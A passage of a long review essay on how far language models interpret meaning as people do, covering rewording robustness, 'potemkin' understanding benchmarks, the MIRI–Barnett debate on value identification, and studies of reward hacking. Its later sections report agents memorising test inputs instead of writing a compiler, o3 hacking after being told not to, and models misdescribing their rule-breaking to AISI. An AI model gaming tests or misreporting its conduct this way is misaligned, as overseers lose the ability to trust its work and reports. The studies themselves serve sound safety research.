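Rewording seems to affect the newest systems less. A 2026 follow-up by Dawson Petersen and two of the original researchers collected new human judgments on similar insurance claims and tested GPT-5. According to Purushothama and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its agreement with people was still lacking. *Speaking of Language* likewise describes leading commercial models as less sensitive to framing than smaller ones, though the leading models can still give an implausible answer when forced to choose between yes and no.

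A model's answers may become steadier without becoming more like people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 hard questions about what is reasonable. The models followed people's judgements fairly well, but their answers varied less than people's and leaned towards governments and corporations. If such a lean persisted however the questions were reworded, a stability test would miss it.

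Models' agreement with ordinary readers should also be compared with that of judges. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez used past American cases and found that models predicted the linguistic consensus about as well as the judges who had decided them. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items. Martínez takes this as support for using models as a supplement, while Purushothama and colleagues think judges should hesitate to use a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Both positions are reasonable, but a judge has to give reasons that the losing party can challenge on appeal, and a model that answers only "yes" gives none.

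Other results make it hard to credit reasoning alone for the improvement. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, some of them reasoning models, on constitutional arguments. Across 196,000 evaluations, the models labelled fewer than 70% of the arguments correctly, and logically irrelevant features swayed them heavily. Some medium-sized models without reasoning did better than the openly available reasoning models. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* gave three leading models legal problems in the words of an expert, a calm layperson and a distressed layperson, the last being the relevant test for someone facing eviction. The effect of the rewording differed between models, and one hardly reacted to it.

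### The dispute over simple puzzles

Insurance claims are hard for people too, so disagreement there is not very surprising. *Does your favorite Large Language Model really grasp what you ask it?* (Leivada, 2024) summarises a 2024 experiment with much simpler material, which Leivada ran with Gary Marcus and others. They gave 400 people and seven models short puzzles, such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. She did, and the question only changes the second half of the sentence from passive to active. People scored close to perfectly. The models did significantly worse as a group, and their answers varied a great deal. Leivada concludes that intelligence and reasoning cannot emerge as a by-product of statistical inference.

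*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), a preprint written in reply, challenged both sides of the comparison between people and models. It repeated the experiment and found that people did very well only when they could look back at the puzzle while answering. When they could not, their scores fell in the middle of the models' range. Which condition is fairer depends on the use. A model always has the full text available, as does a judge reading a policy, which favours letting people look back. In conversation people cannot reread what was just said, so the harder condition is a better guide to ordinary understanding there.

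The published version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), also argues that the first study underestimated the models. It measured the probabilities that Llama-2-70B, an old model, assigned to possible answers, and by this measure the model was almost always right. A model can apparently assign a higher probability to the right answer and still not produce it. Purushothama and colleagues also used probabilities, but even their best model matched people only moderately.

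It found that both people and the weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invite an inference the text does not strictly support. An invented example is "Ann and Tom cooked dinner. Did they cook together?" They may have cooked separate dinners, but most people would say yes. If the answer key says that the text does not settle the question, those people are marked wrong, and so is a model that has learned to read as they do. Some of the models' errors were therefore evidence of human-like interpretation.

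The two sides also disagreed about which sentences are grammatical. The preprint found that ordinary people's judgements were closer to those of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 than to the linguists' ideal, which the first study had used as its standard. GPT-4o agreed well with ordinary people, and its answers moved towards the ideal when it was asked how professional linguists would judge the sentences. This change was right because the new wording asked for a different group's judgements.

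### Sentences with two readings

Rewording the question does not help when the text itself is ambiguous. In *Campos-Chaves v. Garland*, a US Supreme Court case about cancelling deportation orders, the parties disagreed over a condition of the form "not A or B". Suppose a park's rules say that the café opens if the warden has not locked the north gate or the south gate, and one morning only the north gate is locked. The café stays shut if the rule requires both gates to be unlocked, but opens if one unlocked gate is enough.

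Most people take "no dogs or bicycles" to ban both, relying on what they know about parks without having to work out the grammar. A model might read it the same way because it has the same knowledge, or because "no X or Y" usually has that meaning in its training text. The two explanations predict the same answer here but different answers to an odder rule, such as the one about the café. Researchers can distinguish them by changing one cue at a time and checking whether people's readings and the model's change together.

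*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) applies this method to negligence, a vague standard, by repeating on models experiments in which people had judged whether someone was careless. Learning what others usually do in the same situation had swayed people much more than learning whether a precaution was worth its cost. The models responded the same way, although a model following the economic theory of negligence taught in law schools would have done the opposite. The article suggests that training on everyday talk may give models better access to lay reasoning than a judge with years of legal training has.

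A model that responds to the same cues as people is useful for predicting how ordinary readers will interpret something, but less useful when those cues are bad ones. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which US federal judges received case files that were identical except for a legally irrelevant difference in who the defendant was. That difference changed the rate at which they upheld the decision by 45 percentage points. A model that had learned to react to defendants as those judges did would interpret human material as people do, but it would not help a court correct for the bias.

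## Defining a concept correctly and then misapplying it

Besides rewording a question, a tester can ask a system to define a concept and then use it. When Mancoridis and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, it correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then chose words that did not rhyme when writing in that scheme, and when asked, it seemed to recognise this. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that nobody who could give the explanation would answer in this way. If so, a model can pass an exam that people pass only by understanding the subject.

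### Why a short exam can test a person

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet we usually conclude from a good mark that the candidate understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues think this inference works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a single poem can expose the misunderstanding.

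In the formal version, an interpretation is again a function f from cases to 1 or 0. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have, which contains f* and the usual misunderstandings. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions for which this holds for every f in F_h:

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Any person who misunderstands a concept gets at least one keystone question wrong. Suppose people have only three ideas of a haiku: 5-7-5 syllables (the correct one), 5-8-5 syllables, and any poem of three lines. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct idea says no.

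Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models might have. A model might, for example, count syllables correctly unless a poem contains numerals. It would reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass the exam, then misjudge a haiku that mentions the 42 bus. No examiner would check for this, because no person makes that mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only façades. Their main result is that keystones are a valid test of models if F_l = F_h, where F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have.

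This follows from the definitions, but the condition is stricter than necessary. Keystones would also work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings and no others. A perfect score on the keystone can't show whether models meet even this looser condition, because the worrying misunderstandings are the ones the keystone misses. The score is still good evidence of how a model will do on further questions of the same kind, just as success on the held-out photos in the tank story was good evidence of success on similar photos.

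### What the benchmark measured

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by testing seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. As the keystone for each concept, they asked only for a definition. They marked the definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct.

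The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples as fitting or not, generating examples that met certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly. Random guesses on a yes/no question are wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing.

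| Task | Published rate | Doubled? | Answers actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | yes | 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | no | 40% |

Classification has the highest published failure rate, 55%, because the models' 27.5% error rate on that task was doubled. They got 72.5% of the classification answers right, which was better than on the other tasks. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. However, it then halves all three rates, wrongly reducing the rates for generating and editing from 40% to 20%, although these had not been doubled.

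The averages also combine very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate a game theory example, though each had at most nine tries. The editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 edits.

Some of the game theory tasks demand more than the concept. One asked for a game in which, at equilibrium, a player takes the first of two actions with a given probability, say 0.3. At such an equilibrium the other player must do equally well from either action, which requires

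0.3(a − b) = 0.7(d − c)

Here a and b are the other player's payoffs from their two actions when the first player takes the first action, and c and d are the same payoffs when the first player takes the second. Payoff gaps of 7 and 3 would satisfy the condition. The condition constrains the payoffs of the player whose probabilities the task doesn't mention, so a student who understands equilibrium well could easily make a mistake here.

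Errors in classifying the biases are harder to interpret. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a 19-year-old worries that his girlfriend hides her phone from him, and the model has to say whether he shows "naive cynicism" and the "spotlight effect". The majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of the bias classifications wrong, compared with 9% of the game theory ones. But some of the posts are presumably borderline, and disagreeing with two of three psychologists about a borderline case is not much of a misunderstanding.

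Mancoridis and colleagues considered that one definition might be too small a keystone. They simulated larger keystones that also required correct classifications, and found that models which passed these were only modestly more likely to handle ten further questions. If that means getting all ten right, the standard is severe, because a model with a 90% chance on each question would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

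### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept may have one consistent but mistaken idea of it, or several that conflict. To tell these apart, the researchers asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In separate queries, they then showed each model the text it had written and asked whether that text was an example of the concept.

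The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, a rate the paper doubles and reports as 0.22. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 52% of the game theory cases, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Models trained to reason before answering contradicted themselves much less often, at about 2% for both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. A low rate rules out conflicting ideas but not consistent errors, since a model that always took haikus to be 5-8-5 would also score perfectly. The evidence of incoherence is strong for GPT-4o at least, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about what people would do.

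The other automated test goes beyond these 32 concepts. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If it is right, it writes five related questions, answers them and marks its own answers. It also plants a subtle error in an answer and marks that version, so that it can't score well by approving everything. The marks differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling).

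Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking must be wrong, and when it approves a wrong answer, the test misses the mistake. So this is a lower bound on mistakes in general, but many mistakes are not misunderstandings. In the paper's example, a Claude model correctly says that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then makes up a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers "third cousins", then rejects that answer. Many people who know what a second cousin is would miscount the generations in that question.

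The LessWrong author was puzzled that DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the older DeepSeek-V3 on this test (25% against 19%), even though it contradicted itself less on the incoherence test. One possible reason is that a better model inserts subtler errors and so makes its own test harder, though nobody seems to have checked.

### Do people apply what they can define?

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't have a group of people do the same tasks, so they didn't test the claim that people don't fail like this. An appendix lists mistakes they selected because people typically would not make them, which shows that such mistakes occur but not how common they are. The LessWrong post objects that students memorise definitions all the time, although its author also guesses that people's error rate would be lower than 20 to 30%.

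Researchers in mathematics education have studied this gap for decades. In *The Role of Definitions in Example Classification*, Alcock and Simpson (2009) gave definitions of increasing and decreasing sequences to 187 first-year mathematics students at a high-ranking British university that required top school grades. Under these definitions, a sequence is increasing if no term is smaller than the one before it and decreasing if no term is larger, so 3, 3, 3, … is both and 0, 1, 0, 1, … is neither. The students then sorted ten sequences into increasing, decreasing, both or neither, and only 54 of them (29%) got all ten right.

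Each of these answers gives two yes/no verdicts, one on "increasing" and one on "decreasing". About 19.5% of the students' verdicts were wrong, or 0.39 on the doubled scale, compared with 0.55 for the models. The comparison is rough, because Alcock and Simpson deliberately included counterintuitive sequences and the models were tested on other concepts. But it is enough to reject the idea that people with a correct definition hardly ever misapply it.

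The same data support the other half of the theory, that human misunderstandings are few and regular. Ten questions with four options each allow over a million different answer sheets, but seven patterns, which the table groups into five, account for 142 of the 187 students.

| Pattern | Students | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 3, 3, 3, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 54 | neither | both |
| Wrong only on the constant sequence | 30 | neither | neither |
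| "Neither" for every unusual sequence | 17 | neither | neither |
| "Both" and "neither" swapped | 25 | both | neither |
| "Both" for every unusual sequence | 16 | both | both |

The two sequences in the table form a keystone for these patterns, because only the first row has both right. At most 70 of the 187 students could have answered both correctly, and 54 of those were right on everything. The two sequences are therefore a decent test, while the definition is a poor one, since every student had seen it. The remaining 45 students show that people's misunderstandings do not always follow such neat patterns. In a later paper, *Interactions between defining, explaining and classifying*, Alcock and Simpson recall that some students' answers did not fit any single rule.

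That paper also cites earlier studies of the same gap. Vinner and Dreyfus found in 1989 that students who correctly defined the term "function" still misclassified graphs, and Fujita found something similar with pupils and parallelograms in 2012. Part of the explanation is that people generally sort everyday things by their resemblance to familiar examples, and they carry the habit into mathematics, where they are supposed to use the definition.

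People can misapply a definition even when the word is unfamiliar. Asghari, in *Surprises from mathematics education research*, reviews a 2004 study by Edwards, a researcher in mathematics education, and Ward, a mathematician. Ward had bet, wrongly, that his algebra students would have less trouble with terms like "coset", which carry no everyday associations. Eight of them worked with the written definitions beside them, but when they met a new kind of multiplication, they used the rule for multiplying out brackets or merged two sets instead.

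Definitions do help, however. In *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts*, people quizzed on definitions did better than a control group on definition questions, including ones about new scenarios, but no better on questions about how the concepts relate to one another. Physics students interviewed for *Academic Miscommunication in Physics* (2025) similarly said they were comfortable with each idea alone but struggled when an exam question combined two of them in a new way.

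Asking someone to define a concept is a fair test of whether they can apply it for some concepts but not for others. Someone who can define a haiku can probably recognise one by counting syllables. But someone who can define "increasing" may well misclassify the sequence 3, 3, 3, …, and someone who can define "vehicle" still has to decide whether a wheelbarrow counts.

### Why a good definition is weaker evidence from a machine

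People often find definitions hard to produce. When Alcock and Simpson asked 105 students to define or explain "increasing" four weeks after they were taught the definition, only 11 gave the standard condition and fully stated which terms it covers. Someone who can do that has probably thought about the concept. Writing the definition also seems to help, because students who defined or explained the term before classifying sequences did better than students who had only studied a definition.

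A language model has read many definitions of a haiku, so it can recite one more easily than it can apply the concept to a new poem, a problem that may never have appeared in its training text. van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much this familiarity matters. GPT-4 correctly decoded messages written in a simple code 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the method is the same. Models that reason before answering do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

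The philosophy paper *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that people credit one another with understanding partly to keep track of whose competence will hold up on new problems, which is why failing a slightly altered problem counts against someone. The concept also identifies people who can pass on their competence by explaining. People who have one of these abilities tend to have the other, though some brilliant scholars explain things badly. GPT-4o, by contrast, explained the ABAB scheme well enough that a student could have learned it and then used it better than GPT-4o did.

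### Newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their potemkin rates are out of date, and there seems to be no published rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models. Van Duijn and colleagues still cite the result as a sign of shallowness in their October 2026 textbook, and they repeat the claim about people. Other recent experiments have looked for the same gap with different material.

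The clearest sign of progress comes from *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), which changed one condition in each calculation problem so that the usual method no longer applied. Among problems a model had solved in their original form, the weakest of nine configurations failed 36% of the altered versions and the strongest failed 3%. Reasoning reduced these failures for every model but did not eliminate them. The hardest alterations moved a problem past the point where a familiar formula stops working. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations gave the exact answer the researchers had predicted a model would get by using the old formula. Some models also showed the potemkin pattern within a single answer, correctly describing a quantity as the average over a layer and then using it as a flow through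 the surface.

Leading models still do badly when a new rule conflicts with a familiar one. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in worlds with altered physics, and none of the 15 trials passed in full. Typically, a model correctly named the new law, under which a quantity decays at a fixed rate per second, and then calculated with ordinary physics. Suppose, for example, that the new law halves a ball's speed every second. A model that halves the ball's energy instead will calculate that the ball keeps about 71% of its speed after one second, instead of 50%, because energy depends on the square of speed. This is a real failure to apply a stated rule, but people make the same mistake, as Ward's students did when they read a new kind of multiplication as the one they already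 knew.

Even models' grasp of definitions is weaker than the 94.2% suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions rather than write them. They noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they often missed that a definition was incomplete and rejected some correct ones for made-up reasons. A model's ability to define a term therefore doesn't show that it can tell whether a definition is correct.

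Whether F_l is close to F_h depends on which mistakes models make as well as how many, and comparing their mistakes with people's requires people to do the same task. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on everyday causal reasoning. Minor changes to a question often caused both to make mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 87%, significantly more than the people did, but their results were worse at predicting which questions people would find hard. The much smaller Gemma 4 12B best matched people's pattern of successes and failures, though it averaged only 61%. An exam built around human mistakes may therefore be a better test of a mediocre model than of an excellent one, whose few remaining errors could be on questions no examiner would think to ask.

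## Knowing what people mean and acting on it

A system can apply a concept correctly and still not act on it, as when the park gate stays shut to an ambulance although its control system answers that the sign was never meant for ambulances. Better examples or an explanation of the sign's purpose might have corrected a misreading, but they won't help here, because the system already gives the right answer. Perhaps the parks office scores the system on how many vehicles it turns away, in which case the office needs to change the scoring.

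The ambulance driver can't tell whether the gate misread the sign or read it correctly and failed to act on it. To find out, one has to compare what the system does with what it answers when asked, or with what researchers can read from its internal activity. In this section, "knowing" means only that the information shows up in the system's answers or internal activity.

Language models clearly understand requests far better than people expected in the 2000s. Whether that should make people less worried about AI depends on whether they feared it would misunderstand what people mean, or understand but not act on it.

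### A wish without a listener

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time repeatedly until a chosen outcome occurs. You can't instruct it in English, so you use her photograph to help it identify her body and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the sky, far from the centre.

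The device multiplies the odds of each future by the chance that it will not reset that future. If it resets 99% of the time on heads and 1% of the time on tails, a fair coin comes up tails by 99 to 1. Suppose that, in the fire, firefighters are a hundred times likelier to leave your mother 30 metres from the centre than an explosion is to throw her 200 metres. If the device keeps one future in a million at 30 metres and one in a thousand at 200, the explosion gains a factor of 1,000 and ends up ten times likelier than the rescue.

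Suppose you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by blowing the building up. If you forbid explosions, she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You would also have to rule out burns, terror, the death of the family dog, and a rescue that strands her on a desert island. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared all your standards of judgement would be safe, but you would hardly need to tell it your wish.

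The device in this story has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand the user. The user chose to measure distance, which matches what they want only among the rescues they happened to think of. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He says the essay is about how much people would have to build into what such a machine wants.

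### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger of MIRI explicitly distinguished knowing what people mean from acting on it in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 reply to Loosemore whose title became a slogan. Loosemore had argued that a machine too confused to see what people mean by pleasure would be too confused to become dangerous. Bensinger observed that when a wish goes wrong, people assume the genie is stupid, weak or malicious, and overlook the possibility that it understands the wish perfectly but has some other goal.

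His argument depends on the order of events.

1. Programmers start with a modest "seed" system, which then improves itself until it is far more intelligent than they are.
2. They have to give the seed its goals at the outset, when it cannot yet understand an instruction like "be friendly" and they cannot spell out in code what it means.
3. The system judges any change to itself by the goals it already has, so it has no reason to replace them.
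4. It will eventually understand what the programmers meant, perhaps better than they do, but by then this knowledge has no influence on its goals.

MIRI's 2017 research agenda draws a parallel with people, who can understand the process that made them without adopting its purposes. Learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction does not suddenly turn them against contraception.

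The second step describes language models badly, because they are pretrained on human text before they are trained in how to behave. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that such systems have to grasp concepts like helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, though it grants that a system can grasp a concept without being motivated by it. Still, developers who want an honest system can start from one that already tells honest answers from dishonest ones, which Bensinger's programmers could not. The rest of his argument still holds in a weaker form, because training may tie the system's behaviour to some other concept it has learned.

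### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In October 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic. His argument concerns value identification, the problem of obtaining a usable function that takes any outcome and returns a value that people can inspect, telling good outcomes from bad ones as people would. A machine that understands human values does not provide such a function just by understanding them, because it might lie about them or stay silent.

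Barnett first argues that MIRI presented this problem as hard. His evidence includes a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky and a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Soares used an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the flood happened because Mickey had left things he cared about out of the broom's objective.

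Barnett's other premise is that GPT-4 largely does what was supposed to be hard. When asked which of two outcomes is better, it usually answers about as sensibly as an average person, in words that anyone can check. It also generally does what people intend instead of what they literally say. He thinks an average person is the right standard because the burning building essay uses it too. That essay is about "all the judgments you would make", where "you" are an ordinary person whose mother is in a fire. Barnett concludes that value identification is easier than MIRI had portrayed it.

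He deliberately limits this conclusion. He does not attribute to MIRI the view that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and this is the point he most wants readers to remember from his post. He also does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, that value identification is completely solved, or that aligning AI is easy. He regards getting a system to care as the hard part, which remains unsolved.

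### What Yudkowsky and Soares replied

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that getting something into a machine's predictions is a different problem from getting it into the machine's preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Good predictions, he argued, help only as smooth ball bearings would help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get all of it into the preferences. He admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, and so had not worded its older explanations with such a system in mind.

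Barnett thought this answered a claim he hadn't made, since he had never said that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. He accepted another participant's reconstruction of his point, that if a program can ask GPT what is good, a very short piece of code now points to roughly human values, and developers no longer have to get a huge amount of information into the machine's preferences by luck.

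A critic objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks the context, thinks more slowly than the machine and can't follow all its plans, whereas a language model inside the system could share everything the system knows. They seem right that the model would give better advice, but this leaves open whether the system would follow it.

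A more technical reply accepts that the description has become short and asks whether rival descriptions have become shorter still. Write K(V) for the length in bits of the shortest description of human values, and K(V | W) for the length once a system already has W, everything it has learned about the world. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of simplicity, that training favours shorter descriptions and gives each goal a weight of

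2^(−K(goal | W))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V takes a million bits from scratch but only 30 given W, because the system now has the concept "what people value". Suppose also that a rival goal, "whatever people rate highly", goes from 1,000 bits to 20. The rival's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2^999,000 to 2^10, or 1,024. In this example, Barnett is right that things have become enormously easier, but training still favours the wrong goal by about a thousand to one.

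A single example on which two goals disagree would ordinarily overturn those odds. But these two goals disagree only where people rate something wrongly, and the examples come from people's ratings. Soares recalled Yudkowsky describing an AI that finds out which goal its trainers are really rewarding by making something that only looks good to them and seeing whether they rate it highly.

The participants also argued over why preferences should be harder to instil than beliefs. The MIRI side argued that reality "bites back" at false beliefs. A system that is wrong about chemistry makes bad predictions about many other things, while a system indifferent to human welfare can still be excellent at chemistry. An opponent replied that developers decide what training punishes, and can make it punish bad conduct as reliably as bad chemistry. The response was that training acts on behaviour, so a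 system that behaves well only because it has worked out that its makers want good behaviour is scored the same as one that shares their values.

Soares thought that Barnett was testing the wrong ability. He considered it easy to see that you should call for help when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but hard to single out concepts that remain good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can. He did not think ordinary people could do that directly either. He suggested pointing the system at whatever careful people would conclude after much thought. Given that indirect route, he did not consider learning values all that hard, and he put choosing a good target at less than a fifth of the alignment problem. He thought most of the difficulty lay in getting a system to pursue any chosen target at all. He also warned against using a model's picture of human judgement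 as the target in place of careful people, because small flaws in the picture could lead to large differences in the outcome.

Barnett answered that Soares was underrating GPT-4's grasp of moral nuance, and asked him to name something people could do in this area that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed a slightly different test, which was to train a model only on text up to 1990, ask it what a superintelligent machine should do, and see whether it came up with the indirect approach by itself. He expected the upcoming models to fail, but thought the test was only loosely related to the ability in question.

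### What people say and what they would endorse

Another participant suggested that the two sides were using "human values" for different things. Barnett meant roughly what people report when asked what they value or would do. MIRI often meant what people would endorse if they knew more, thought longer and heard the best arguments, an idea Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can supply the reported values, and so can an ordinary person. Working out what people would endorse on reflection might take new moral ideas, which are perhaps as hard to find as scientific discoveries.

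The two meanings can differ greatly. A model that had learned only from opinions common in 1750 could have reported them accurately while accepting slavery, which most descendants of the people who held those opinions would condemn. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay with the molecular smiley faces leans towards the reflective meaning, since it holds that people have not yet imagined most borderline cases and would need moral argument to decide them.

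Barnett accepted part of this diagnosis, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised developers to begin with limited systems for specific tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Yudkowsky had estimated that this restriction reduced the difficulty only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Still, a limited system would not need a complete account of what humanity would endorse on reflection. It would need to tell acceptable ways of doing its task from unacceptable ones, and GPT-4's answers are evidence about whether models can do that.

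On this narrower question, Barnett has the better argument. Models matched people well on clear cases of word meaning and insurance claims but less well on cases that divide people, so "about as well as an average person" needs qualifying. His conclusion allows for that, since he claimed only that the problem was easier than MIRI had made it sound. Sensible answers to familiar dilemmas are much weaker evidence about a system that reshapes the world according to its idea of the good, and they are irrelevant if the system doesn't act on them.

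### Meaning that a model registers and does not use

Since 2023, researchers have looked inside models to see whether the right interpretation is present when the behaviour is wrong. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied messages whose literal content differs from what the sender wants to accomplish. An invented example is a colleague who pastes in a draft speech without asking anything but probably wants comments.

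All six models in the study represented the sender's intent internally, but three did not act on it by default. The researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity, meaning a pattern of numbers they could strengthen or weaken, that was closely tied to the intent. Strengthening it in those three models was as effective as an explicit instruction at making them respond to the intent. The paper adds that the difference between models may have as much to do with how readily each one offers feedback as with ability. A model that has learned not to volunteer criticism is following a norm of politeness, which some users would prefer.

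*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in agents, which are models that take a series of actions towards a goal. Okcu and colleagues placed agents in simple grid worlds described in text, and estimated what they believed about their situation by asking them and by reading their internal activity. They also inferred from the agents' choices how much value each action seemed to have for them. The agents often represented the relevant facts and values more reliably than they acted on them. Grid worlds don't involve anyone's wishes, though, and an agent that knows where the exit is but walks the wrong way may simply be bad at choosing moves. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

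### Scoring well by unintended means

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that whoever set it did not intend, is a more worrying gap between knowing and acting. A programmer's tests are a proxy, like the distance from the burning building. They match what the programmer wants as long as the agent writes the program honestly.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures how far coding agents exploit that difference. Each task has a description of the desired software, a set of visible tests that check its features one at a time, and hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. The amount of reward hacking is taken to be

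gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

An agent that passes all the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 points. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained, and smaller models had larger ones.

The gap alone does not prove that an agent knew better. A mediocre but honest programmer could also write features that work separately and fail together, which would explain why smaller models do worse. Some individual cases are clearer. One agent, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run), produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a memorised table. A model able to write this very likely knew that it was not a compiler.

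An explicit prohibition is a cleaner test because it leaves less to interpret. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tested five models from 2024 and 2025 in four scenarios adapted from work by the research groups Palisade and METR, with another model judging the results. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often after an instruction not to, which agreed with METR's and Palisade's earlier findings about o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than both the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4, so the results don't suggest a steady trend in either direction.

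Newer figures come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that the task's rules forbid or that lies outside its scope. Every model that AISI checked for this, in tests of computer security skills, attempted it some of the time. The measured rates are probably too low, since the automated monitor may miss cases. They did not rise or fall consistently with the models' ability, and AISI infers that the way developers train a model has a large influence on the rate.

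When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often said that the rules allowed it. Some may have believed this because they had misread the task. Models do misread what a test permits, as in the 2026 incidents where agents mistook real systems for part of an exercise. But when a model has just broken a rule, its account of what the rule meant is unreliable. Showing the rule and the action to a fresh copy of the model, with no stake in the attempt, and asking whether the action broke the rule would be more informative.

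In some cases, the reasoning that models write while they work shows whether they knowingly went against what people intended. Often the reasoning did not mention the forbidden action at all. In other cases, a model considered whether the action would be cheating and then took it. As far as present evidence can show, those models knew what people intended and acted against it, but these examples don't show what share of all the cases are like this.

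### Pressure from a failing task

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a model depart from what it knows its user wants. It starts from the observation that people often cheat when a task is going badly and the goal seems out of reach. From everyday stories that contained no hacking, the researchers extracted a direction in the activity of three openly available models that tracks how badly things are going. On hard or impossible coding tasks, this signal rose over the turns that led up to a hack.

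In one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, weakening the signal moderately reduced cheating more than weakening similar signals for desperation or for the impossibility of the task. When the signal was weakened much further, the agent stopped recognising its own failures and interpreted failing tests as passing. Because an intervention aimed at the agent's conduct also damaged its interpretation of evidence, failures of interpretation and failures of conduct may be harder to separate inside a network than in theory.

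The signal is also an unreliable warning of hacking. In GPT-OSS-20B, it distinguished runs that ended in hacking from runs that ended in an honest solution, but not from runs that ended in honest failure.

### What the evidence does to each side

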